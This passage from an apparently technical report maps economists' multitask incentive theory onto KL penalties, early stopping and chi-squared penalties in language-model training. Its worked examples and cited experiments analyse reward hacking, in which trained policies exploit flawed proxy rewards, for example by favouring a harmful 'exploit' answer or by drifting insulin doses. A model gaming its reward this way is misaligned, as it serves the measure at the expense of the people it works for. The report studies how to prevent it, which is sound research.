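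Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the designer uses these values as rewards and β is 1, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23 percent of the time, and the user gets an average value of 1.23. If the designer exaggerates the difference by setting the rewards at 0 and 3, the neutral answer's share rises to 69 percent and the user's average value to 1.69. With only two answers, cutting β to one third would have the same effect.

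Wang, Lin and colleagues cap the reward to limit how far the model can move, and prove that the best reward has only two levels. Answers above a threshold earn the cap and answers below it earn nothing. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with, so it differs from prompt to prompt. In the example it is 1.69.

Their theorem assumes that the designer knows what the user values. The three-answer example from the previous section shows what can happen when she doesn't. The reward model scored a harmful trick above the better answer, and with β = 0.5 the trick made up 54 percent of the answers. With a two-level reward capped at 1, the trick earns no more than the better answer, and its share falls to 2 percent. The average true value is 0.77, higher than at any β in that section's table. But the method is safe only if the cap stays low. With a cap of 2.5, the threshold rises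 above the better answer's score, so only the trick earns a reward and its share reaches 60 percent.

Wang, Lin and colleagues used a smoothed version of the two-level reward to steer two 8-billion-parameter models as they generated text, without retraining them. In one setup, the average reward was 2.95 without steering, 3.26 with the ordinary reward and 3.40 with the shaped one. GPT-4 judged the answers from shaped rewards at least as good as those from ordinary rewards 67 percent of the time. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the shaped reward did better.

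An appendix compares the setup with a standard contract. The reward model corresponds to the contract, and the cap to a limit on what an employer can pay. The appendix cites Holmström's 1979 work on single-task contracts, but not the 1991 multitask paper.

### The missing comparison

A literature search found no paper that explicitly compares the economists' case for weak incentives with KL penalties, though the search was too limited to rule one out. Some papers cite both literatures for other purposes. For example, *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) cites Holmström and Milgrom as well as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The paper studies when a designer can get a better result by giving several copies of a model different rewards and combining their outputs. This is closer to the economists' advice on dividing tasks between jobs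 than to their advice on how strongly to tie pay to measured performance.

The economists' reasoning does appear informally in an online discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. One commenter doubted that people would ever be able to give good feedback on complex tasks. If they can't, the commenter argued, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing bad feedback. Holmström and Milgrom's homeowner faces the same problem with her builder.

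Wang, Liu and Blanchet, whose regret method appeared in the previous section, call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because a model that stays near its reference policy is still maximizing the wrong reward. Kerr, who wanted managers to fix the measure first, would probably have agreed. The economists would reply that a low piece rate was meant only to limit the harm from a measure that nobody can fix.

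## Working out a KL coefficient as a piece rate

A low piece rate and a KL penalty both weaken the influence of a flawed measure. This section uses the standard formulas to derive how closely the two correspond. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, so the result is not established.

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

average proxy − β × KL

Dividing by β changes the size of this quantity but not which policy is best, so the same policy maximizes

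(1/β) × average proxy − KL

An agent on a piece rate chooses her efforts to maximize

b × (average P) − C

The two objectives have the same form if the piece rate b equals 1/β. A penalty of β = 2 corresponds to a piece rate of 0.5, and β = 0.1 to a piece rate of 10. Wang, Lin and colleagues call 1/β the "reward strength".

KL divergence takes the place of the agent's cost of effort, C, and the reference policy takes the place of the work she would do unpaid. At b = 0 the policy stays at the reference, where KL is zero, just as an agent on a fixed wage does the amount of work that minimizes C.

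In terms of b, the best policy under the penalty is

policy ∝ reference × exp(b × proxy)

If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^b, which is 2.7 at b = 1 and 20 at b = 3. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives the same solution for models that generate images and other data, so the match extends beyond text.

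Some economic models resemble a language model more than Holmström and Milgrom's does. In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025), the agent directly chooses the probability of every level of output, at a cost that depends on her choice. The principal's profit can then be highest when only one or two outputs are possible. A KL penalty rules this out if the reference policy has more than two possible answers, because each of them keeps some probability at any finite b.

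### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has a plain answer, a good answer and an exploit. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and −3.

| b | β | Good answer | Exploit | Average proxy | Average true value | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no training | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
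| 0.5 | 2 | 51% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 63% | 32% | 1.28 | −0.34 | −0.88 |

At first, training mostly shifts probability from plain answers to good ones. The exploit's probability grows by a larger factor, but it starts at 1 percent. By b = 3, probability has shifted to the exploit from the good answer as well. The average true value peaks near b = 1.06 and returns to its starting level by about b = 1.86.

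The last column shows why the peak is where it is. Raising b by a small amount δ multiplies each answer's probability by about

1 + δ × (its proxy reward − the average proxy reward)

Answers that score above average gain probability, and the others lose it. The change in average true value is the sum of each answer's change in probability times its true value, which equals δ times the covariance of V and P under the current policy. The covariance is positive when answers with above-average proxy rewards tend to have above-average true values. Average true value therefore rises with b while the covariance is positive and falls once it is negative.

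Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove a similar condition for soft best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program picks one at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy scores. They first convert the scores to percentile ranks, and they call the point where the covariance reaches zero the "hacking threshold". In one test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers to a prompt. Once n reached about 50, soft sampling at the best strength gave about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer.

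Average true value can have more than one turning point as the strength increases, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one, whatever the true reward looks like. If, in the example, a hundredth of the exploit's probability goes to a brilliant answer with a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of 10, the average true value is 0.50 at b = 1, 0.30 at b = 3 and 1.41 at b = 4. The KL solution guarantees a single peak only under some further condition, for instance that true value rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases. So a designer who sees true value fall can't always conclude that more optimization would make it worse, although she'd need a good reason to expect a recovery.

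### Which covariance to measure

The relevant covariance is the one among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, because the policy doesn't choose the prompts. A reward model can look accurate just because it gives high scores to answers to easy questions and low scores to answers to hard ones. As in Baker's distinction, the state of the economy can make value and measure move together in an employer's records even though the agent's effort moves them in opposite directions.

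The covariance also has to be measured under the current policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes how a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy can stop doing so as optimization leads to states that the base policy rarely reached. In its traffic simulation, the policy that exploits the reward makes cars stop indefinitely on highway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on ordinary driving would provide little evidence of how the reward scores it.

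Because the solution has an explicit form, a designer can estimate the curve before training. She samples answers from the reference policy, has someone judge their true value, and reweights them by exp(b × proxy). Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method also uses pairs of proxy and true scores to find the best strength. They acknowledge that requiring some true scores is a limitation, but the method uses them only once, and they can come from a stronger, more expensive judge.

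This procedure can fail when exploits are rare. Suppose the reference policy produces the exploit once in 100,000 answers instead of once in 100. A sample of 1,000 answers will miss it 99 times out of 100, and the estimated curve will then rise without turning down. A designer who then chose b = 10 would get the exploit 36 percent of the time and an average true value of −0.44. Designers can use the covariance condition to find exactly where to stop only if they already have examples of what goes wrong.

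### Putting a price on KL

To choose b exactly as economists do, a designer would maximize a surplus, with KL subtracted from the true value as the cost of effort. Suppose she counts each nat as a cost of one unit of reward. Her surplus is then V − KL. As b rises, average V changes at a rate equal to the covariance, and KL grows at a rate of b times the variance of the proxy. The surplus is largest when the two rates are equal:

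b = Cov(V, P) / Var(P)

Both terms depend on the policy, and therefore on b. If b is small, the policy has barely moved from the reference policy, so the designer can use the values under the reference policy. The formula then has the same form as Baker's, with the covariance in place of his average product and the variance in place of his average square. In the example, it gives 0.1824/0.2619, or about 0.70.

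The match with Baker is exact if V and P follow a joint normal distribution under the reference policy. In that case training shifts the averages but leaves the covariance and variance alone. Compared with no training, the gain in surplus is

b × Cov(V, P) − ½b² × Var(P)

which is Baker's expression for surplus in new notation. If the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error of the same variance, the best b is one half. The designer then gains half as much as she would by rewarding the true value directly. In general that share is the squared correlation of V and P, which takes the place of cos²θ.

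In the three-answer example the formula is only approximate, and 0.70 is too high because the covariance falls as the exploit becomes more common. The surplus is largest at about b = 0.48, where it is 0.41, compared with 0.36 for no training. At b = 1.06, where true value peaks, the surplus is only 0.32, so a designer who really lost one unit per nat would do better not to train at all than to train to that peak.

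### Who pays for KL

An hour of hard work tires the teacher, and the district has to compensate her or she will leave. When a policy moves by a nat, usually nobody bears a similar burden. Engineers do speak of spending a "KL budget", as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, but the phrase refers to distance from the initial model, and nobody saves anything by leaving part of the budget unspent.

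A model that moves far from the reference model may write less fluently or give less varied answers. The designer wants fluency and variety for their own sake, so these losses belong in V. If she includes them there and also subtracts KL, she counts them twice.

One exception is *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026), which derives the KL penalty from a game in which KL is the statistical cost of becoming distinguishable from the reference policy. The best β is the largest reward obtainable per unit of distinguishability. The paper calls this a "shadow price", the economists' term for the value of relaxing a limit slightly. The surplus calculation therefore applies when a trained model needs to be hard to tell from the original, because a nat then has a price.

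Most designers lose nothing from KL itself, and this changes the advice. In the normal case the covariance never falls, so if KL causes no loss, the true value keeps rising with b and the best b is infinite, compared with ½ earlier for the same proxy. In the three-answer example, the best b is 0.48 if each nat counts as a loss of one unit, 0.68 if it counts as a loss of half a unit and 1.06 if it counts as no loss. The best b stays finite in this last case because the covariance turns negative.

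The case for a KL penalty therefore resembles Holmström and Milgrom's argument more than Baker's. In Baker's model with several tasks, a stronger bonus for a distorted test still raised V, and it did harm only because the extra effort cost more than it was worth. That harm disappears when KL has no cost, but displacement remains. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1, so raising the exploit's probability lowers the probability of some other answer, much as the builder's time spent on speed reduces the time he can spend on care.

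### Stopping time as a piece rate

Early stopping fits the same formula under certain conditions. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, study an idealized form of natural-gradient training, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how much it changes the model's parameters. They prove that after training for a time t with no penalty, the policy is exactly the one that maximizes

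average reward − (1/t) × KL

where KL measures the divergence from the starting policy. So t does the work of 1/β, and therefore of b.

For a single prompt with a finite set of answers and a fixed reward, natural-gradient training makes the logarithm of each answer's probability grow at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the average. A small increase in b produces the same change. After a time t, training has multiplied each answer's original probability by exp(t × proxy), apart from the rescaling that makes the total 1. In the example, the engineers should stop at t = 1.06.

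If they use a penalty as well, the policy follows the same path but slows down as it approaches the end point that β sets. Solving for its position gives

b = (1 − e^(−βt)) / β

With β = 0.5, training to completion ends at b = 2, where the true value is 0.31. Stopping at about t = 1.5 gives b = 1.06 and the peak value of 0.48. In this idealized setting, the penalty and the stopping time control the same quantity, so a designer who can choose the stopping time well gains nothing from the penalty. This result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It doesn't fit later experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, in which the penalty helped even though all the runs used early stopping.

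Real training departs from the ideal in ways that could explain the difference. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitesimal steps, a policy that can adjust every probability separately, and use of the natural gradient. Ordinary gradient training, with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, changes each parameter in proportion to the answer's current probability, so an exploit that starts at 1 percent barely moves at first. In the example, its probability initially falls relative to the good answer's, and the average true value rises above 0.65, which no choice of b can achieve. The exploit eventually takes over, but stopping training in time would give a higher true value than any KL penalty.

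Ordinary gradients also have a drawback when several answers tie for the highest reward. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which analyzes ordinary gradient training on reasoning problems, reports that without a KL penalty the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, and equally valid but rarer ones disappear. Even a vanishingly small penalty changes this outcome. By contrast, Müller and Cayci's result implies that natural-gradient training ends at whichever of the highest-reward policies is closest to the starting policy, so the tied answers keep their original proportions.

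### The size of the reward

A piece rate has a definite meaning because the worker compares it with an effort cost that the employer didn't choose. A model's designer chooses both the rewards and the KL coefficient β, and multiplying both by ten leaves the policy unchanged. Without a penalty, as in the self-driving car example, the size of the rewards doesn't affect the best policy. Multiplying them by ten only makes natural-gradient training reach each point on its path ten times sooner. Calling a model's rewards "weak" therefore has no meaning until the designer has fixed a penalty or a stopping time.

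Rescaling the reward while holding β fixed changes b, sometimes by accident. In one comparison, Wang, Lin and colleagues standardized each prompt's rewards by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A model steered this way had an average reward of 2.65, compared with 3.10 when steered with the original rewards and 2.95 without steering. They attribute such failures to the rewards having no upper limit. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a larger effective b to prompts whose answers differ little in reward, which may be where the differences are least reliable.

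An upper limit on the reward also restricts how far the policy can move. The trained policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, so its KL can't exceed b times its gain in proxy reward. If rewards lie between 0 and B, KL is at most b × B nats. A designer can therefore limit movement by lowering either b or B, whereas an employer who caps a bonus still has to worry about what the worker does below the cap.

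### No risk premium and no salary

The risk premium ½rb²σ² has no counterpart for a language model, because a model doesn't have to be compensated for risk. Random variation in a judge's scores from one scoring to the next may slow training, but it doesn't lower the best b.

A reward model's errors are fixed once its training ends. If it happens to overrate a phrase, it does so every time, and the policy can learn to use that phrase. A teacher's luck with test scores, by contrast, varies from year to year. An error that would count as noise in a teacher's pay can therefore act as distortion in a reward model.

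Holmstrom and Milgrom point out in a footnote that manipulation can take the place of noise in their model. If an agent can waste resources by manipulating the measure, the principal weighs that waste against the useful work that incentives produce. With a suitable cost of manipulation, the best incentives are identical to those in the model with noise. The exploit in the three-answer example has a similar role.

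The salary S also drops out, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the terms exp(b × proxy) by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. In a contract, the salary divides the surplus and keeps the agent from leaving. The model can't leave, so the designer doesn't need a salary to keep it.

The two kinds of agent also respond differently to the first small incentive. Holmström and Milgrom's builder shifts all his hours to speed as soon as the homeowner offers any bonus for it, so the best b can be exactly zero even for a very good measure. A policy under a KL penalty changes gradually, and a small positive b helps whenever the covariance under the reference policy is positive. This means b = 0, the counterpart of a fixed wage, is rarely best. But Khalaf and colleagues found that when a proxy is always at odds with the true reward, the best choice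 is to leave the reference policy unchanged.

In Baker's model, the loss from too strong an incentive has no limit, because the agent keeps adding costly effort. In the three-answer example, the loss from an excessive b is limited, because the average true value can't fall below −3, the value of the exploit. But the average approaches −3 quickly, as the exploit's share rises from 32 percent at b = 3 to 91 percent at b = 6.

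### When the reference policy is poor

A strong KL penalty, like a fixed wage, works well only if behavior is already good without incentives. If the reference policy is poor, a small b preserves its faults.

Suppose the model gives the good answer only 4.9 percent of the time, the exploit 0.1 percent and the plain answer the rest. The exploit is a tenth as likely as before, so the designer can safely use a stronger incentive, and the best b rises to about 1.9. But the average true value at this b is only 0.15, compared with 0.48 in the original example. An employer faces the same choice with a worker who does little without a bonus, because an incentive strong enough to get her working also directs her effort toward what is measured.

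The reference policy can also rule out training altogether. If it still gives the plain answer 60 percent of the time but produces the exploit more than about 4.3 percent of the time, the covariance is negative from the start, and every positive b lowers the true value. Only the policy has changed, so the reward model alone isn't enough to determine the right β. Thiele similarly found that two people in identical jobs may need different contracts.

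Unlike an employer, the designer can address this directly by first training the reference policy on better examples, which is like changing a worker's habits before setting her bonus. Kerr doubted that organizations could reliably change what people want, but supervised fine-tuning is a routine step for a language model.

### Banning answers

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can forbid an activity as well as adjust pay. The counterpart for a language model is to give certain answers a reference probability of zero or filter them out.

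If the designer removes the exploit from the three-answer example, true value always rises with b. At b = 3 it is 0.93, compared with −0.34 when the exploit is available.

Bans and incentives combine differently in the two settings, however. Holmström and Milgrom advise employers to ban more when incentives are weak, because a worker with little reward for her job spends too long on private projects. A higher b discourages those projects but encourages exploits, because an exploit raises the measure. Banning the exploit adds only 0.03 to the true value at b = 0 but 1.27 at b = 3. A designer who relies on strong rewards therefore needs the most thorough list of forbidden answers, although she can list only the exploits she foresees.

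### Separate strengths for separate prompts

The remaining remedy in the 1991 article is to put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the other tasks in a separate job. A developer could similarly use a large b for prompts with reliable rewards and a small b for the others.

Suppose half the prompts ask for essays, with the three answers above. The other half are math problems that the reference policy solves 40 percent of the time, and a program awards 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The best single b for both is about 1.55, which is too high for the essays and too low for the math, and the average true value is 0.60. Using b = 1.06 for the essays and b = 5 for the math raises the average to 0.74.

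In the formula, one model can do both jobs. Each prompt has its own probabilities and its own penalty, so strong rewards for math take nothing away from the essays. Holmström and Milgrom needed two workers because one worker's attention is limited. Wang, Lin and colleagues use the independence between prompts. The threshold in their shaped reward depends on the prompt, which in effect gives each prompt its own reward strength.

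Actual models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on math can change how a model writes essays. If the interference is strong, the developer may have to train two models after all and send each prompt to the right one. But sending prompts to different models can't separate two qualities of the same answer, such as an essay's style and its accuracy, even if the reward model measures style well and accuracy badly. Both come from the same words.

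## 2023–2026: How much restraint a given distortion calls for

In Baker's formula, the best piece rate b is proportional to cos θ, where θ, the measure's distortion, is the angle between the efforts that raise the measure and the efforts that raise true value. Since 2023, researchers have derived similar rules for AI training, in which the quality of the proxy determines when to stop or how large a penalty to use. Baker's principal knows the distortion and maximizes surplus, whereas the designer in the newer work knows only how far the proxy may be from the true reward, not in which direction, and wants a result that holds in the worst case.

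### Where training meets a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that take many actions in a row. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action, just as Baker multiplies efforts by their effects. A reward function can then be drawn as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the arrows for the proxy and the true reward, leaving out anything that no policy can affect. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically.

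In Baker's model, a larger bonus moves the agent further in the measure's direction without limit, and V keeps rising as long as θ is below 90°. But a policy can't keep moving in one direction, because no frequency can fall below zero. When training reaches such a limit, it follows the boundary in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

In an invented example, a recommender system starts with an empty page and can add up to one unit of news and two units of video. Each unit of news adds 0.8 to the proxy and each unit of video adds 0.6, so the proxy vector has length 1. Training adds news and video in a ratio of 4 to 3 until news reaches its limit, when video is at 0.75. After that, it can only add video.

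Suppose the designer knows that θ is 45°. The true reward could then be 0.99 per unit of news and −0.14 per unit of video, or 0.14 per unit of news and 0.99 per unit of video.

| Stage | Proxy | True reward if video is harmful | True reward if video is valuable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News runs out | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Video runs out | 2.00 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

Until the news runs out, the policy moves along the proxy's arrow, and the gain in true reward depends only on the angle between the two rewards. The gain is therefore 1.25 × cos 45° = 0.88, whichever true reward is the right one. Baker's employer can likewise set the bonus rate b from the angle and the lengths of the arrows, because his agent never leaves the proxy's arrow. Once the policy turns, the gain depends on which way the true reward leans, and the angle θ doesn't specify that.

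Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

They prove that below this threshold the next step would lower at least one true reward within θ of the proxy, and that above it the step would lower none. (Their printed pseudocode has the inequality reversed.) In the example, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.6 after it. Since 0.6 is below sin 45°, which is 0.71, the designer should stop at the turn. If θ were 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and she could continue, because video would be worth at least 0.12 a unit under every true reward within 30° of the proxy.

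The threshold agrees with Baker's cos θ at both extremes. With an undistorted proxy, the designer can train to the end because sin θ is zero, and Baker's employer pays the full rate. At 90°, the designer should stop at once and the employer should pay nothing.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and random networks of up to 512 states. They generated the true and proxy rewards at random, so they knew θ exactly. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized harder. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

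In most experiments the true reward did not fall, so stopping early could only lose reward. Even when a fall is possible, the rule can give up a lot of reward. In the recommender example, the designer gives up a possible gain of 1.24 to avoid a possible loss of 0.18. If she thought both true rewards equally likely and cared about the average, she would keep adding video. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

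### Correlation under the reference policy

The angle θ weights every action equally, including those a sensible model almost never takes. In the earlier example, the prompt had a plain answer, a good answer and an exploit, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true values of 0, 1 and −3. The angle between these rewards is 136°, so they are more opposed than aligned. Training with a moderate KL penalty still helped, because the reference policy produced the exploit only 1 percent of the time.

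The 2025 version of *Correlated Proxies* includes this in its definition of a proxy, which must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. The paper calls this correlation r, a letter used earlier in this report for dislike of risk. In the three-answer example, r is 0.60. Baker's ρ is a different correlation, between the effects of extra effort on the measure and on value.

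The main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward over the reference policy:

true gain / σᵥ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

Here σ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the policy has moved. To make the guaranteed improvement as large as possible, the designer trains the policy to maximize

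average proxy − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

The proof splits the proxy into a part that moves with the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it under the reference policy. The standard deviation of this error is σ√(1 − r²). If a policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is χ², the average error can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting this bound from the proxy gain leaves an improvement that can't be due to error.

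The penalty weight is 0.80σ when r is 0.6, 0.44σ when r is 0.9, and still 0.14σ when r is 0.99. If r is treated as the cosine of an angle, the weight is σ times the sine of that angle, like the stopping threshold above. In Baker's model, the share of the attainable surplus lost to distortion is the square of the sine, which is 19 percent at a cosine of 0.9 and only 2 percent at 0.99. A designer who guards against the worst case therefore needs noticeable caution even when the distortion is so slight that Baker's employer loses very little surplus.

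Baker's warning about misleading records also applies to r. Suppose that among answers to the same prompt the proxy is exactly the reverse of the true reward, each with a standard deviation of 1, but that easy prompts raise both, with a variance of 99. Then r is 0.98, which would look reassuring to a designer who ignored σ. With σ at about 10, the penalty's weight is 1.99. By changing its answers, the policy can raise the proxy by at most 1 for each unit of √χ², which is less than the penalty, so the penalty correctly keeps it at the reference policy.

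### Chi-squared and KL divergence

For a single prompt, χ² is the sum over all answers of each answer's new probability squared divided by its old probability, with 1 subtracted from the total. The table compares χ² with KL divergence when one answer's probability rises and the others' probabilities shrink in proportion.

| Change in one answer's probability | KL divergence | √χ² |
| --- | --- | --- |
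| 50% to 70% | 0.082 | 0.4 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 10 |

A KL penalty can be the same for a change that makes a common answer somewhat more common and one that makes a very rare answer 10,000 times as likely. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, whereas χ² depends on the ratio itself. Answers that exploit a reward model are often rare at first, so a χ² penalty restrains them more than a KL penalty does.

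In the three-answer example, the theorem's penalty weight is 0.41. The best policy under this penalty gives the good answer 94 percent of the time and the exploit 6 percent. Its average true value is 0.78, compared with 0.36 for the reference policy and 0.48 under the best possible KL penalty. The theorem guarantees only 0.61, because it allows for worse errors than this proxy has.

*Correlated Proxies* tests the two penalties on language models and in several simulations. For language models, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy set the insulin doses. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength.

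| Training | Language model | Diabetes (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | Same as on actions | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | Same as on actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | Not tested | −43.4 |

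Training without a penalty was disastrous in both cases. The evidence that χ² beats KL is much weaker. For language models, the difference was 0.13, while the standard deviation across KL runs was 0.27. The researchers also needed the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, to find the best strength for each penalty. They report that χ² worked over a wider range of strengths, which would help a developer who has to guess.

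### Situations reached and actions taken

In the diabetes simulation, the choice between KL and χ² mattered far less than what the penalty compared. A penalty on actions compares the doses that two policies would give in the same situation. With this penalty, the trained policy gave slightly less insulin each time. No single dose was unusual, but the patient's glucose gradually drifted far outside the healthy range.

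Suppose the reference policy skips a dose once in 10,000 decisions, the trained policy skips one in 100, and a skipped dose puts the patient in lasting danger. The two policies differ by only about 0.04 nats per decision. After 100 decisions, though, the patient has a 63 percent chance of being in danger under the trained policy and a 1 percent chance under the reference policy.

A penalty on situations as well as actions applies to the dangerous condition directly. The χ² version achieved 86 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, while neither penalty on actions alone improved on the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that the theorem's guarantee can't extend to penalties on actions alone, because for nearly any such penalty there is some environment in which a policy scores better on the penalized proxy and worse on the true reward.

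The distinction disappears when a chatbot gives a single answer to each prompt, because its answers don't affect which prompts come next, but it matters for a model that holds long conversations or uses tools. A developer can't calculate how often such a model reaches each situation, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and estimated χ² from its output.

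The guarantee can also be too weak to use. For any r below 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs a case in which some policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward, but the guaranteed improvement is not positive for any policy. The safest choice is then to keep the reference policy, much as Holmström and Milgrom's homeowner pays her builder a fixed fee.

### Preparing for every compatible reward

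Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best if an adversary picks the true reward from all those that have correlation r with the proxy. Let z be the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The best policy maximizes

z − (√(1 − r²)/r) × √(χ² − z²)

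In the formula, √χ² is the total distance the policy has moved, and z is the distance it has moved in the proxy's direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, √(χ² − z²) is the distance it has moved sideways, so the penalty applies only to sideways movement. The penalty's weight is the tangent of the angle whose cosine is r, which is 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 1.33 when r is 0.6. Karwowski and colleagues had derived a rule of the same form in 2023, with a weight based on tan θ, but it was for choosing the best policy overall instead of a stopping point. Their rule also has no reference policy and gives rare and common actions equal weight.

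To move straight along the arrow, training would multiply each answer's probability by

1 + t × (its proxy reward − the average proxy reward)

where t is the size of the move and the average is the reference policy's. True value then rises by exactly t times the covariance of V and P under the reference policy, whatever errors the proxy has. A KL penalty agrees with this formula only for small moves. After that, it raises the probabilities of high-scoring answers exponentially, which is why the covariance condition requires the designer to keep measuring.

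In the three-answer example, t can rise to 2.44, where the plain answer's probability reaches zero. The policy then gives the good answer 95 percent of the time and the exploit 5 percent, and the average true value is 0.80. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the policy should stop there because raising the proxy further would require changing direction. Baker's employer would usually stop earlier on the same line, since he also has to pay for the agent's effort.

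Liu and colleagues compared their method with the one from *Correlated Proxies* in five settings. Theirs was designed for the worst case, where it generally did better. On the true reward, it did better in two settings and worse in three. In one of those three, with language models, it raised the reward from 15.97 to 16.32, while the older method reached 16.51. The comparison somewhat favors the older method, because its penalty strength was chosen using the true reward.

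### Restraint leaves the proxy as it was

Wang and colleagues, who called the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", point out that it has the same effect as a limit on how far the policy may move. They would rather correct the reward itself, and use KL divergence only to judge how much correction it needs. They justify this with a known inequality:

average error under the trained policy ≤ (KL + K)/λ

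where λ is any positive number and K depends on λ and on the size of the reward model's errors under the reference policy. As KL grows, so does the possible error, and their method makes a larger allowance for it.

The inequality is useless when K is infinite, which happens if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can then fail completely. For example, if the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t², purely through error, answers above 1,000 score 2,000 on average. Raising their share from one in a million to 1 percent adds about 20 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats. Raising the share of answers above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 points, but with a divergence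 of only 0.00015 nats. A policy can thus reach any level of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no change in true value. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but using the best text they found 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and future reward models could have heavier tails, a problem that capping the reward would remove.

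Wang and colleagues are right that restraint doesn't repair the proxy. But the reference policy contains information that the proxy lacks, and a KL penalty uses it. In the three-answer example, nothing in the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 marks the top answer as an exploit. The exact solution that Wang and colleagues derive for a single prompt always gives the top-scoring answer the largest share, at least one third here, however much error it allows for. With the best KL penalty, the exploit's share is about 5 percent, because the reference policy rarely produced it. (Their practical method starts training from the reference policy, so it keeps some of this information if training ends early.)

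### Estimating the distortion

All these rules need a value for θ or r, and the experiments show how much the results depend on it. Liu and colleagues trained policies under different assumptions about r. The table shows their true reward in the diabetes simulation and in a small game where a robot waters tomatoes. The game's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.

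| Assumed r | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −48.2 | 0.37 |

No value of r worked well in both. Liu and colleagues suggest a moderate r, around 0.3 or 0.4, when a designer has no other basis for choosing, but in the diabetes simulation both values gave worse results than no training. In theory, assuming too low an r should make the policy more cautious but never worse than the reference policy. The poor results probably come from approximations in training, such as the estimate of how far the policy has moved.

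Underestimating θ can also do more harm than overestimating it. Karwowski and colleagues point out that a designer who overestimates θ only stops too soon, while one who underestimates it may do as badly as if she had no stopping rule. Baker's employer favors a low piece rate for a similar reason.

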